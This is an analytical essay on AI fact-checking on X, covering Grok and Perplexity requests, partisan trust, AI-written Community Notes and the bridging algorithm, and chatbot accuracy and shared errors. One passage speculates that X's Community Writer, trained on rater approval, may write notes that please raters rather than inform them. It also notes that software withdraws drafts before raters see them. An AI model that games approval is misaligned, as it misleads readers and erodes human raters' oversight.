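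A panel that endorses an AI after checking only easy claims could give it unearned credibility on hard ones. Suppose a panel of liberals and conservatives examines 100 disputed claims, agrees on 60 of them, and finds that the AI matches its judgment on 57 of those. The AI scores 95%, but only on the claims the panel could agree on. The panel should also publish the other 40, and should choose all 100 at random from the claims users ask about, so that neither side can leave out claims it finds awkward.

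Scientific American's *The Psychology of Fact-Checking* proposes "adversarial fact-checking" by teams of liberals and conservatives, who would put both sides' arguments in the same report if they could not agree. Readers could then compare the arguments on unsettled claims. But one member could make a settled question look open by refusing to concede, so the team would also need a rule for when disagreement is reasonable. Opponents would have to accept that rule before they knew which claims it would affect.

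## Observation of Grok and Perplexity fact-checks on X

People on X request fact-checks themselves, in public and often in the middle of an argument, whereas participants in experiments read them because researchers ask them to. Records of the requests on X show which AI people ask and whose posts they question, but not whether they believe the answers.

### Who asks, and whose posts they question

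In 2025, Renault and colleagues counted every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity during the study, 1.67 million in total. Perplexity is an AI search company whose bot also answered users who tagged it. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. They also found that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

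Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity, according to a summary by Rand, one of the researchers. If X had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, Republicans would make up about 61% of the people asking Grok and about 46% of those asking Perplexity. Partisans have begun to favor different AI products, though much less strongly than liberals did in the experiment by He and colleagues. Convenience may explain some of the difference, since Grok comes with X and many people probably tag it without considering an alternative.

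Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts checked. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions* reports the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds, including the users who write and rate Community Notes. This agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one company's politics. But it doesn't prove that the bots are fair, because LLMs may have learned any bias in the fact-checkers' published work.

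People on X see many posts from accounts they already agree with, and some may ask Grok about these posts hoping it will confirm them. A Republican who asks Grok about a Republican's post may therefore not be hostile to it.

### How reliable the answers were

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third.

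Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Ratings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok on X and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok 4 through its developer interface and human fact-checkers | 64% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

These figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy. Those people disagreed with each other on more than a third of posts, so even a perfect fact-checker would score well below 100%. Still, the bots people were using on X did significantly worse than the humans, while the version available to developers did about as well.

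The gap looks smaller in a revised version of the paper from September 2026. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) now counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts, on which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often than in the earlier version. Glauser gives another reason for caution, reporting that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading.

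Wack and Warren's own, more recent data come from a 10% random sample of replies posted in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 requests. They excluded requests about posts that had been deleted or were themselves replies. Grok gave a definite verdict on 19,042 of the remaining posts and called 51.4% of those true.

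Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of 600 of these verdicts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates exclude the cases that Perplexity could not resolve. Outright contradictions were fairly uncommon in both years, so the comparison with the 52.6% agreement in the 2025 data doesn't show that either bot improved.

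Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. Most answers therefore did not give readers who distrust Grok the kind of evidence that suspicious participants relied on in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 US adults to estimate how often Grok rates the claims people ask it to check as true. The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range, which includes the actual figure. Americans as a whole don't seem to assume that Grok debunks or approves everything. But someone could guess the overall rate correctly and still expect most of the "true" verdicts to go to the other party's claims, so these estimates reveal little about perceived fairness.

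### Naming the bot

Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 US participants to find out whether people believe these answers. The LLM fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants learned which model had written the fact-check, however, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

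Republicans were presumably more receptive, since they are more likely to use Grok and, as Rand notes, trust in it is highly polarised. But a gap between the parties does not show whether naming Grok helps or hurts overall. Suppose an unnamed fact-check moves members of both parties by 10 points. If naming Grok changes this to 12 points for Republicans and 8 for Democrats, the gap is 4 points and the gain and loss cancel out. If it leaves Republicans at 10 and cuts Democrats to 6, the gap is still 4 points, but naming Grok has only made the fact-check less persuasive.

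DiGiuseppe and Robison reduced ChatGPT's influence by telling people that it was biased. In Renault and colleagues' study, naming Grok was enough to produce a partisan reaction, probably because many participants already had an opinion of the bot or of Musk. This supports the idea that a product's reputation can act like a repeated warning.

Perplexity's result is harder to interpret because its users on X lean Democratic, yet its name did not divide participants. Many of them may have known too little about the company to judge its politics. If so, a less famous brand has an advantage with distrustful readers, but could lose it if a prominent politician attacks the company. The result also means that the politics of a bot's users don't reliably predict who will believe it.

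### What a request shows

People who distrust Grok don't have to ask it anything. The Democrats who do ask presumably trust it more than other Democrats do, so usage data are least informative about the people who would be hardest to persuade.

Some requests aren't sincere. Wack and Warren had an LLM classify the requests in their data, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these made little difference to Grok's share of "true" verdicts, but it matters a great deal when requests are treated as a sign of trust.

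Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a broader sample of 169,137 posts that tagged Grok between March and May 2025, along with its replies. About 18% asked it to verify something, 12.5% were part of a debate and 9.9% were jokes. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, analysed 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 and classed 21.7% as fact-checking. (These shares are higher than the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, probably in part because the studies cover different months and languages and define fact-checking differently.)

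Mei and colleagues also describe the roles Grok plays in arguments. As a "truth arbiter" it settles a question that several users are disputing, and as an "advocate" it supports one user's side. A user who wants support may quote Grok's answer if it helps and ignore it otherwise, and so could send dozens of requests without ever accepting an unwelcome verdict.

In Bobek and colleagues' data, 76.8% of users had tagged Grok only once, and 1.46% had done so five times or more. This is weak evidence that most people tried it and lost interest, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who appears once may have asked many times. If a sample caught a tenth of all requests, about 80% of the people in it who had asked five times would appear only once. The sample also starts on the day X introduced the feature, when many people would have been trying it out.

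People who appeared more than once asked for debate in 18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for those who appeared once. They asked for verification less often (15% against 20.2%). Frequent users seem more inclined to bring Grok into an argument, where Little and Nunnari's results suggest people reason in the most partisan way.

Few people see the answers. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions and no likes, and half of the replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 or fewer views after two days, so the main reader is usually the person who asked. The author of the questioned post usually has the most reason to resist the verdict, since they did not choose to consult Grok and may see the answer as an attack.

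Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren observed whether anyone accepted Grok's answers. X could find out more by delaying a random selection of Grok's replies for a day, then comparing how often authors deleted their posts and other users reposted them when replies were delayed or immediate. Because this would measure only behaviour, a short survey of the same users could measure belief.

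### Corrections that drew no insults

People who dispute a claim by asking Grok may also avoid personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok, on five subjects including election denial, vaccines and climate change. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the user, while none of the Grok corrections had.

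A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have several causes besides Grok. Caramancion randomly sampled corrections from X but could not randomly assign users to a method. People who write their own corrections may be more combative, or may have opponents who already dislike them.

The two kinds of correction also differed in content, because Caramancion counted a bare question to Grok, such as whether a claim was true, as a correction. Asking a question is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong, so it might have drawn fewer insults even if the user had asked another person.

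The rules for including corrections may have widened the gap further. Each correction needed at least one reply, and Grok's own answer could have met that requirement. Some of the Grok corrections may therefore have had no human replies, and no chance of an insult. If that was true of 30 of the 50, only 20 could be compared fairly. The study also counted only attacks on the user, so insults aimed at Grok would not appear in the results.

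Caramancion warns against reading the result as proof that Grok prevents hostility. A better test would ask volunteers to correct false posts and randomly assign each correction to appear either in the volunteer's own words or as an answer from Grok with the same content. Even then, fewer insults would not mean that more people believed the correction, because people might just think it pointless to insult a user who had only asked a bot.

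### When Grok rules against the side it was marketed to

Musk's company marketed Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but the bot more often finds fault with posts from Republicans. *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (Fast Company, 2025) reports that Grok has also contradicted Musk, for example by telling users that the evidence did not support his claim that the far left was "murderously violent". *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Grok's judgments on controversial topics were similar to those of its main competitors.

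A conservative who expects Grok to favor conservatives has good reason to take these verdicts seriously, because they go against that expected bias. In the worked example, a "false" verdict was far more persuasive from a body friendly to the reader than from an AI biased against the reader.

Each unwelcome verdict also makes Grok look less friendly. Suppose a conservative reader sees a 95% chance that Grok resembles the friendly body and a 5% chance that it resembles the biased AI. Grok then rejects three claims that the reader had thought 80% likely to be true. The reader's confidence should fall to 40% in the first claim, 60% in the second and 74% in the third. After all three verdicts, the reader should see only about a 9% chance that Grok resembles the friendly body.

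Favourable verdicts can slow the loss of credibility. Under the same assumptions, one "true" verdict on an equally plausible claim offsets most of the damage from one "false" verdict. Grok called about half of the questioned posts true in early 2026, so conservatives who use it regularly should see it confirm some of their side's claims as well as reject others. Community Notes can't build credibility this way, because X does not display notes saying a post is accurate.

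If Democrats think Grok favours Republicans, its name should make its verdicts less credible to them mainly when it confirms Republican claims. A Democrat who gives a Republican claim a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 9% if Grok calls it false, almost exactly as with a fair AI. If Grok calls it true, the Democrat should raise it only to 66%, compared with 90% for a fair AI.

The overall split between the parties that Renault and colleagues found could mean that people give more weight to verdicts that go against a bot's perceived side, or simply that they prefer a bot they associate with their own side. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to separate the results by verdict and by which party the claim helps. If statements against interest are more persuasive, Republicans should be more convinced by a "false" verdict on a Republican claim when it is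 credited to Grok than when it is credited to an AI they think is liberal.

Grok's leanings may also be changing. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (October 2026) described a test in which researchers made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used developer interfaces and forbade the models to hedge, which OpenAI said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Choosing a candidate is also a matter of values, so a model could favour Republicans and still judge their factual claims fairly.

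Grok's answers can shift considerably within a few months. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July. With strongly liberal simulated users, the average score for the position Grok took fell from 9.24 to 4.41, though it took a position in fewer than a third of its replies. Someone who has watched Grok for months and learned which way it leans may be judging its latest verdict by an older model's answers.

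## Observation of AI-written Community Notes

Grok can answer on X without anyone's approval, and few people see most of its replies. A Community Note appears directly under a post, but only after users who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. AI systems now write more than half of the notes X displays. The ratings therefore test, outside the laboratory, whether people with opposing politics will approve a correction they know an AI wrote.

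### How the bridging algorithm chooses notes

Volunteer contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If X counted votes, the larger political side could decide what everyone saw. It uses bridging instead, which ranks notes by approval from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which they built as Twitter employees. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

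predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Leniency is how generous a rater is with all notes. The last part is positive when the rater's and the note's viewpoints are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. It chooses all the scores together to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, and people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with opposite viewpoints. In practice, left-leaning raters mostly get negative viewpoint scores and right-leaning raters positive ones.

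Whether a note appears under the post depends only on its own helpfulness score, which had to reach 0.40 in the 2022 version. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1 judge two notes. Suppose also that the general average is 0.20 and every rater has a leniency of zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from 80 left-leaning raters | 95% | 70% |
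| Approval from 20 right-leaning raters | 15% | 70% |
| Approval from all 100 raters | 79% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.40 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Note A would win a vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to a shared viewpoint, which leaves a helpfulness score of only 0.35. The algorithm attributes none of Note B's support to a shared viewpoint, so all of its approval above the general average counts as helpfulness, and X displays it.

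Note A would score even lower if the 20 right-leaning raters never saw it. The ratings alone would not show whether its 95% approval came from helpfulness or viewpoint. The algorithm penalizes large scores, five times more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so it would attribute about five-sixths of the excess approval to viewpoint and give Note A a helpfulness of about 0.13. More approving raters from the same side would not raise that score much.

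X has since added further rules. One blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, even if most of the ratings are favourable, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

X admitted the first AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. One LLM searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from the left, centre and right. Another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. X told raters that an AI had written the notes.

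The system published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. (Only about half of the posts had notes of both kinds, but the main results were similar when the researchers dropped the rest.)

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI, which could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI's. The typical AI note got 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and the penalty on large scores reduces scores most for notes with few ratings.

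Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. In their main analysis, they modelled individual ratings instead of the final outcome and adjusted for each rater's habits and politics. In the other, they kept only people who had rated every note on a post and recalculated the helpfulness scores from those ratings alone. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have qualified for display was not.

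The last column of the table shows the AI's advantage in the main analysis, on the scale from 0 to 1. An advantage of 0.10 is equivalent to one rater in ten switching from "not helpful" to "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes: average rated helpful | Human notes: average rated helpful | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% | 0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% | 0.01 |

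After the statistical model adjusted for differences between raters, right-leaning raters liked the AI notes about as much as the human ones. The raw percentages show a larger gap because they lack this adjustment and give every note equal weight, including notes with very few ratings. On both measures, the AI notes' advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters.

A second version of the model used each rater's exact viewpoint score instead of three groups. It implies that the AI notes' advantage disappears at a score of about +0.55 on the right, and that raters further right prefer human notes. On the left, the advantage lasts until about −1. The estimates for the most extreme raters are rough because the model assumes a smooth curve. But the AI's extra approval clearly came from the centre and left, not from the right, where distrust of fact-checkers is highest.

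This is still a reasonably good result for the AI. Right-leaning raters knew that an AI had written the notes and, as a group, did not mark them down. We can't tell whether the label affected their ratings, because every AI note carried it. They may have preferred the AI's text but disliked that an AI wrote it, or had no strong feelings about either.

Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. Among those who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58% credited the AI notes with good sources and 48% with unbiased language, compared with 51% and 46% for human notes. Among those with complaints, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and posts on X in 4.2%, while human writers cited Reuters in 1.6% and posts on X in 18.7%.

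The AI did worse than human writers on one complaint. Among critical raters, 37% said the AI's note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street Institute found the same weakness in other AI writers, one of which correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a pop-culture joke. A reader who already thinks fact-checkers are humourless or hostile to their side may find a pointless correction as irritating as a wrong one.

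### The AI writer that X's own team runs

Li and Bakker's system was small. The largest, "Community Writer", belongs to the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the notes that X displayed.

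Outsiders can run AI writers too. Applicants first submit 50 trial notes. These must have working links and contain no abuse, and a model must predict that raters will find them relevant and free of opinion. Accepted writers may publish more notes per day as more of their notes are approved. By the time of the paper, 32 accounts had published notes and 19 were still active.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and draft notes, and other models discard drafts they predict raters will reject. After publishing a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. One of the two Grok versions was trained on what raters had found helpful, so it may have learned to write notes that please raters as well as inform them.

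Human raters still decide which notes X displays, and the AI has no vote. But software limits their control by choosing most of the posts that get a proposed note, picking the draft and withdrawing some notes before many people have rated them. Raters can block a bad note or write a better one, but they can't approve a note that the system discarded.

Miller and colleagues run the system they are assessing and have an interest in its success. Readers can check some of their claims, since X publishes the notes, the ratings and much of the code. An outside count also makes the 52% figure plausible. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The share had grown very fast since the autumn of 2025, when Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10%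 of the notes visible each day.

In R Street Institute's figures for September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of the notes by 24 AI writers and 8.9% of those by people. Part of this gap exists because about 18% of the human notes argued that a post was *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human figure would be about 11%. AI writers also had to pass a test first, and the two groups mostly wrote about different posts. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, which is more informative, and found a much smaller advantage for AI.

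X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written in the first three months. Revision generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. Grok often adopted factual corrections and extra context, but rarely subjective judgments about policy.

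X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, even though collaboration gives sceptics some influence over what the AI writes and so might be expected to make the notes more acceptable to them. De and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a shortage of ratings. Many collaborative notes were also on posts that had attracted no other note, and those posts may have interested fewer people.

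### What approval from opposed raters proves

X displays a note only if people on both sides approve of it, so how often AI notes are displayed is more telling than the approval of those that are. They seem to be displayed about as often as human notes when they have had a similar opportunity. Li and Bakker compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

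R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones, though this comparison has the same faults as the overall one. An AI can therefore write corrections that some people on each side accept, even on political subjects.

However, the people who accept them are not typical partisans. They volunteered to rate fact-checks, which someone who despises fact-checking is unlikely to do. The original algorithm narrowed the group further by ignoring raters unless at least 66% of their early ratings matched the eventual outcome. Together with a similar rule for note writers, this removed about half of all raters. The rule was meant to keep out careless and malicious users, but it would also remove an honest sceptic who regularly disagreed with the consensus. "Raters who usually disagree" were therefore people who disagreed with each other fairly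 often but still tended to accept the notes that were eventually approved.

Agreement among raters on X is also weaker evidence than an independent check, because they read the AI's argument and sources before judging them. Some will open the links or already know the subject, but others will be persuaded because the note is well written.

A "helpful" rating also doesn't show that the note changed the rater's mind. A conservative may approve a note because they already thought the post was false. Li and Bakker did not separate the ratings by which party each note helped, so we don't know how often right-leaning raters approved AI notes that helped the other party. This would be the most useful thing to learn about distrustful people from X's data. Researchers could find out by classifying each post by the side it favours, as He and colleagues did with headlines, and comparing the ratings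 for AI and human notes within each group.

Approval doesn't prove that a note is accurate either, although the notes' record seems good on at least one subject. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. Those notes were written before X allowed AI writers.

### How notes affect readers

The evidence on whether notes change beliefs comes mainly from notes written by people. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, showing some of them misleading posts alone and others the same posts with notes that the algorithm had scored highly. The notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had found a 41% reduction, but the team had used that survey to choose the algorithm, so the figure probably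 overstates the effect of the notes it selects.

The notes did not significantly change how accurate people said the post was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still felt the post expressed a larger truth. Someone who asks partisans only whether a post is "accurate" could therefore miss a change in what they believe.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment on what makes notes credible. In it, 1,810 Americans saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. The misleading posts carried a short flag from experts, the same flag from community fact-checkers, a full note, or nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 59 for the expert flag, 57 for the community flag and 63 for the note. Crediting ordinary users instead of experts did not raise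 trust, so the gain must have come from the explanation. This is encouraging for AI writers, which can explain a judgment even though they aren't the reader's peers.

The gain in trust from notes was smaller where distrust was greater. When a misleading post favoured their own side, Trump supporters trusted a note only 2.3 points more than an expert flag, compared with 6.4 points for Biden supporters. Among people who said they rarely relied on fact-checks, notes brought no significant gain.

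But Trump supporters' beliefs changed more than their trust did. Replacing the flag with a note made them rate misleading posts from their own side 4.5 points more misleading. As with warning labels, people can accept more of a correction than their opinion of its source would suggest. The experiment used only real notes that had already won approval on X, and showed them only on misleading posts, so participants never saw a mistaken or badly written note.

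These findings don't show how readers react when they know that an AI wrote the note. According to Miller and colleagues, the purple text that identifies AI notes appears on the rating form and on a separate page with details of the note, so someone scrolling past may never see it. AI writers also have random pseudonyms, such as "Zesty Walnut Grackle", which Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, identified as the most prolific contributor that autumn. A Democrat who distrusts Grok could easily accept a note by Grok without knowing it. Not knowing the source may well make readers easier to persuade, but it would be an awkward way to build trust in AI, because they might feel deceived when they found out.

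Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren matched with Community Notes data, 84.4% had no note by October 2026, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes defending questioned posts as accurate, but X could not display any of them.

The gaps are probably widest on the most divisive subjects. A partisan who sees notes under their own side's posts and none under an equally false post from the other side may conclude that the system is biased. But the note may be missing only because too few people rated it or because the raters couldn't agree.

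### Whether AI tools displace human writers

AI could discourage human contributors to Community Notes. Some may stop contributing because they can ask Grok instead, and others may give up if an AI keeps writing notes before they can.

Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in proposed notes and suggested, but did not claim to have shown, that LLMs may be replacing them. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and any other changes on X in spring 2025 could have contributed to the decline.

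Bobek and colleagues found that Grok requests and Community Notes mostly concerned different posts, and that a request to Grok did not predict whether a post would later get a note. They conclude that the two systems complement each other. But because they compared posts with one another, they could have missed a general loss of interest, in which people who had got used to asking Grok wrote fewer notes about everything.

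At first, AI writers seem to have added notes without driving human writers away. The R Street Institute found that people wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline. That period ended before AI notes became the majority.

Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as additional to the notes people write. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes proposed only by AI writers and 30% only by people. They take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some of those people might have written a note if the AI had not, and the Community Writer was usually first when it and someone else both proposed one.

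The figures suggest that people now write fewer of the notes that X displays. For every 100 notes X displayed before AI writers arrived, it displayed about 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, people and the other AI writers together wrote about 89, so the number written by people must have fallen by at least a tenth.

AI may not be the main cause of that fall. Indicator reported that the worldwide pool of contributors was already shrinking in 2025, though the number writing in Japanese grew. That October, when AI writers had barely started, Indicator described signs of fatigue among volunteers, with roughly 90% of all notes going unpublished. X could measure displacement properly by keeping AI writers away from a random selection of flagged posts and counting the human notes those posts received.

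Losing raters would hurt credibility more than losing human writers. An AI can draft as many notes as X allows, but X displays a note only after it has about ten ratings, including some from people who usually disagree with each other. In June 2026, more than half of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten ratings.

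## From experiments to whole populations: errors, incentives and control

Human raters can block an AI-written Community Note, but nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. A few companies supply most of those answers. If most of the public comes to rely on these answers, it will matter a lot how often they are wrong, whom they reach, what the companies train their models to do and who decides what counts as neutral.

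### How accurate current systems are

In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, fact-checks from GPT-3.5, a now obsolete model, did not improve discernment. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when GPT-3.5 wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them. Human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by almost 16 points. GPT-3.5 could not offer this benefit because it confirmed so few true headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts GPT-3.5's "unsure" answers as errors and puts its accuracy at 52%.

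Chatbots that search the web do much better. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best four got 90–96% right, and GPT-5 got 85%. In a one-day check without answer options, the best systems scored 11–13 points lower. Models that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored 19–70% when the researchers added a false detail to the question. This matters for fact-checking because someone who asks a chatbot about a post is often repeating somebody else's false premise.

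Other tests use claims already known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists working with NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and failed less often than ordinary search results did.

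None of these tests of false claims included true ones, so a chatbot that called everything false would get full marks.

Matching professional fact-checkers' ratings is a harder test. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Web search helped unevenly. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90.

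The low scores exaggerate the problem, because the test counts "mostly true" as an error when the correct rating is "true". The high score is less impressive than it looks, since PolitiFact's articles explain PolitiFact's ratings. But it suggests how much chatbots depend on human fact-checkers. If platforms stop paying for that work, as Meta has in the United States, chatbots will have fewer such articles to find.

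A correct verdict can also come with faulty reasons. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, even when given the source document. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases in a study by 22 public broadcasters. The EBU and BBC report on that study also shows that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% over time. Those issues could be of any type, so neither figure is a rate of wrong verdicts.

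The study by He and colleagues probably gives the most relevant accuracy figures for simple verdicts on recent political headlines. Its chatbots, which were instructed to consult fact-checking sites, judged 80–91% of headlines correctly. A general-purpose chatbot without those instructions may do worse.

### What an error rate does to beliefs

We can combine those accuracy figures with the trust changes in the same study. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale after a correct verdict and fell by 0.96 after a wrong one. If a chatbot is right about a share *p* of true headlines and wrong about the rest, then

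average change in trust = 0.93 × *p* − 0.96 × (1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy, the net gain in trust is about 0.74 points (0.84 − 0.10). The gain vanishes at about 51% accuracy (0.96/1.89). For false headlines, where the aim is to lower trust, trust falls by 0.78 points after a correct verdict and rises by 0.45 after a wrong one.

| Share of verdicts that are correct | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
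|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.93 | −0.78 |
| 90% | +0.74 | −0.66 |
| 80% | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| 65% | +0.27 | −0.35 |
| 50% | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The second experiment gives similar results for true headlines, with a gain of 0.88 at 90% accuracy and a break-even point of 48%. On average, then, people who listen to a chatbot of current quality should end up better informed, even though they also believe its mistakes.

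These estimates are rough. Some of each change may be regression to the mean, the headlines that the chatbots misjudged may have been unusual, and the formula leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts, which can matter a great deal. With GPT-3.5's mix of answers to true headlines (15% right, 20% wrong and 65% unsure), the first experiment's figures imply a loss of almost half a point of trust. The second experiment's figures imply almost no change, because in that experiment "unverifiable" verdicts slightly raised trust in true headlines.

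The average gain in trust also doesn't show whether people hear the same errors. Suppose a thousand people each consult a different adviser, every adviser gets 90% of claims right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On any given claim, about 100 people hear the wrong answer and 900 could correct them. If all thousand instead ask one chatbot with the same accuracy, the average gain in trust is the same, but on one claim in ten they all hear the wrong answer. Comparing answers won't reveal the error, because everyone was told the same thing.

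People with several independent advisers can also catch mistakes by comparing their answers. If each of five such advisers is right 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one claim in 100. Asking one chatbot five times offers much less protection. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts when different people asked about the same headline. A single shared error about a candidate in the last days of a campaign could do more harm than many scattered ones, because it would push many voters in the same direction before anyone corrected it.

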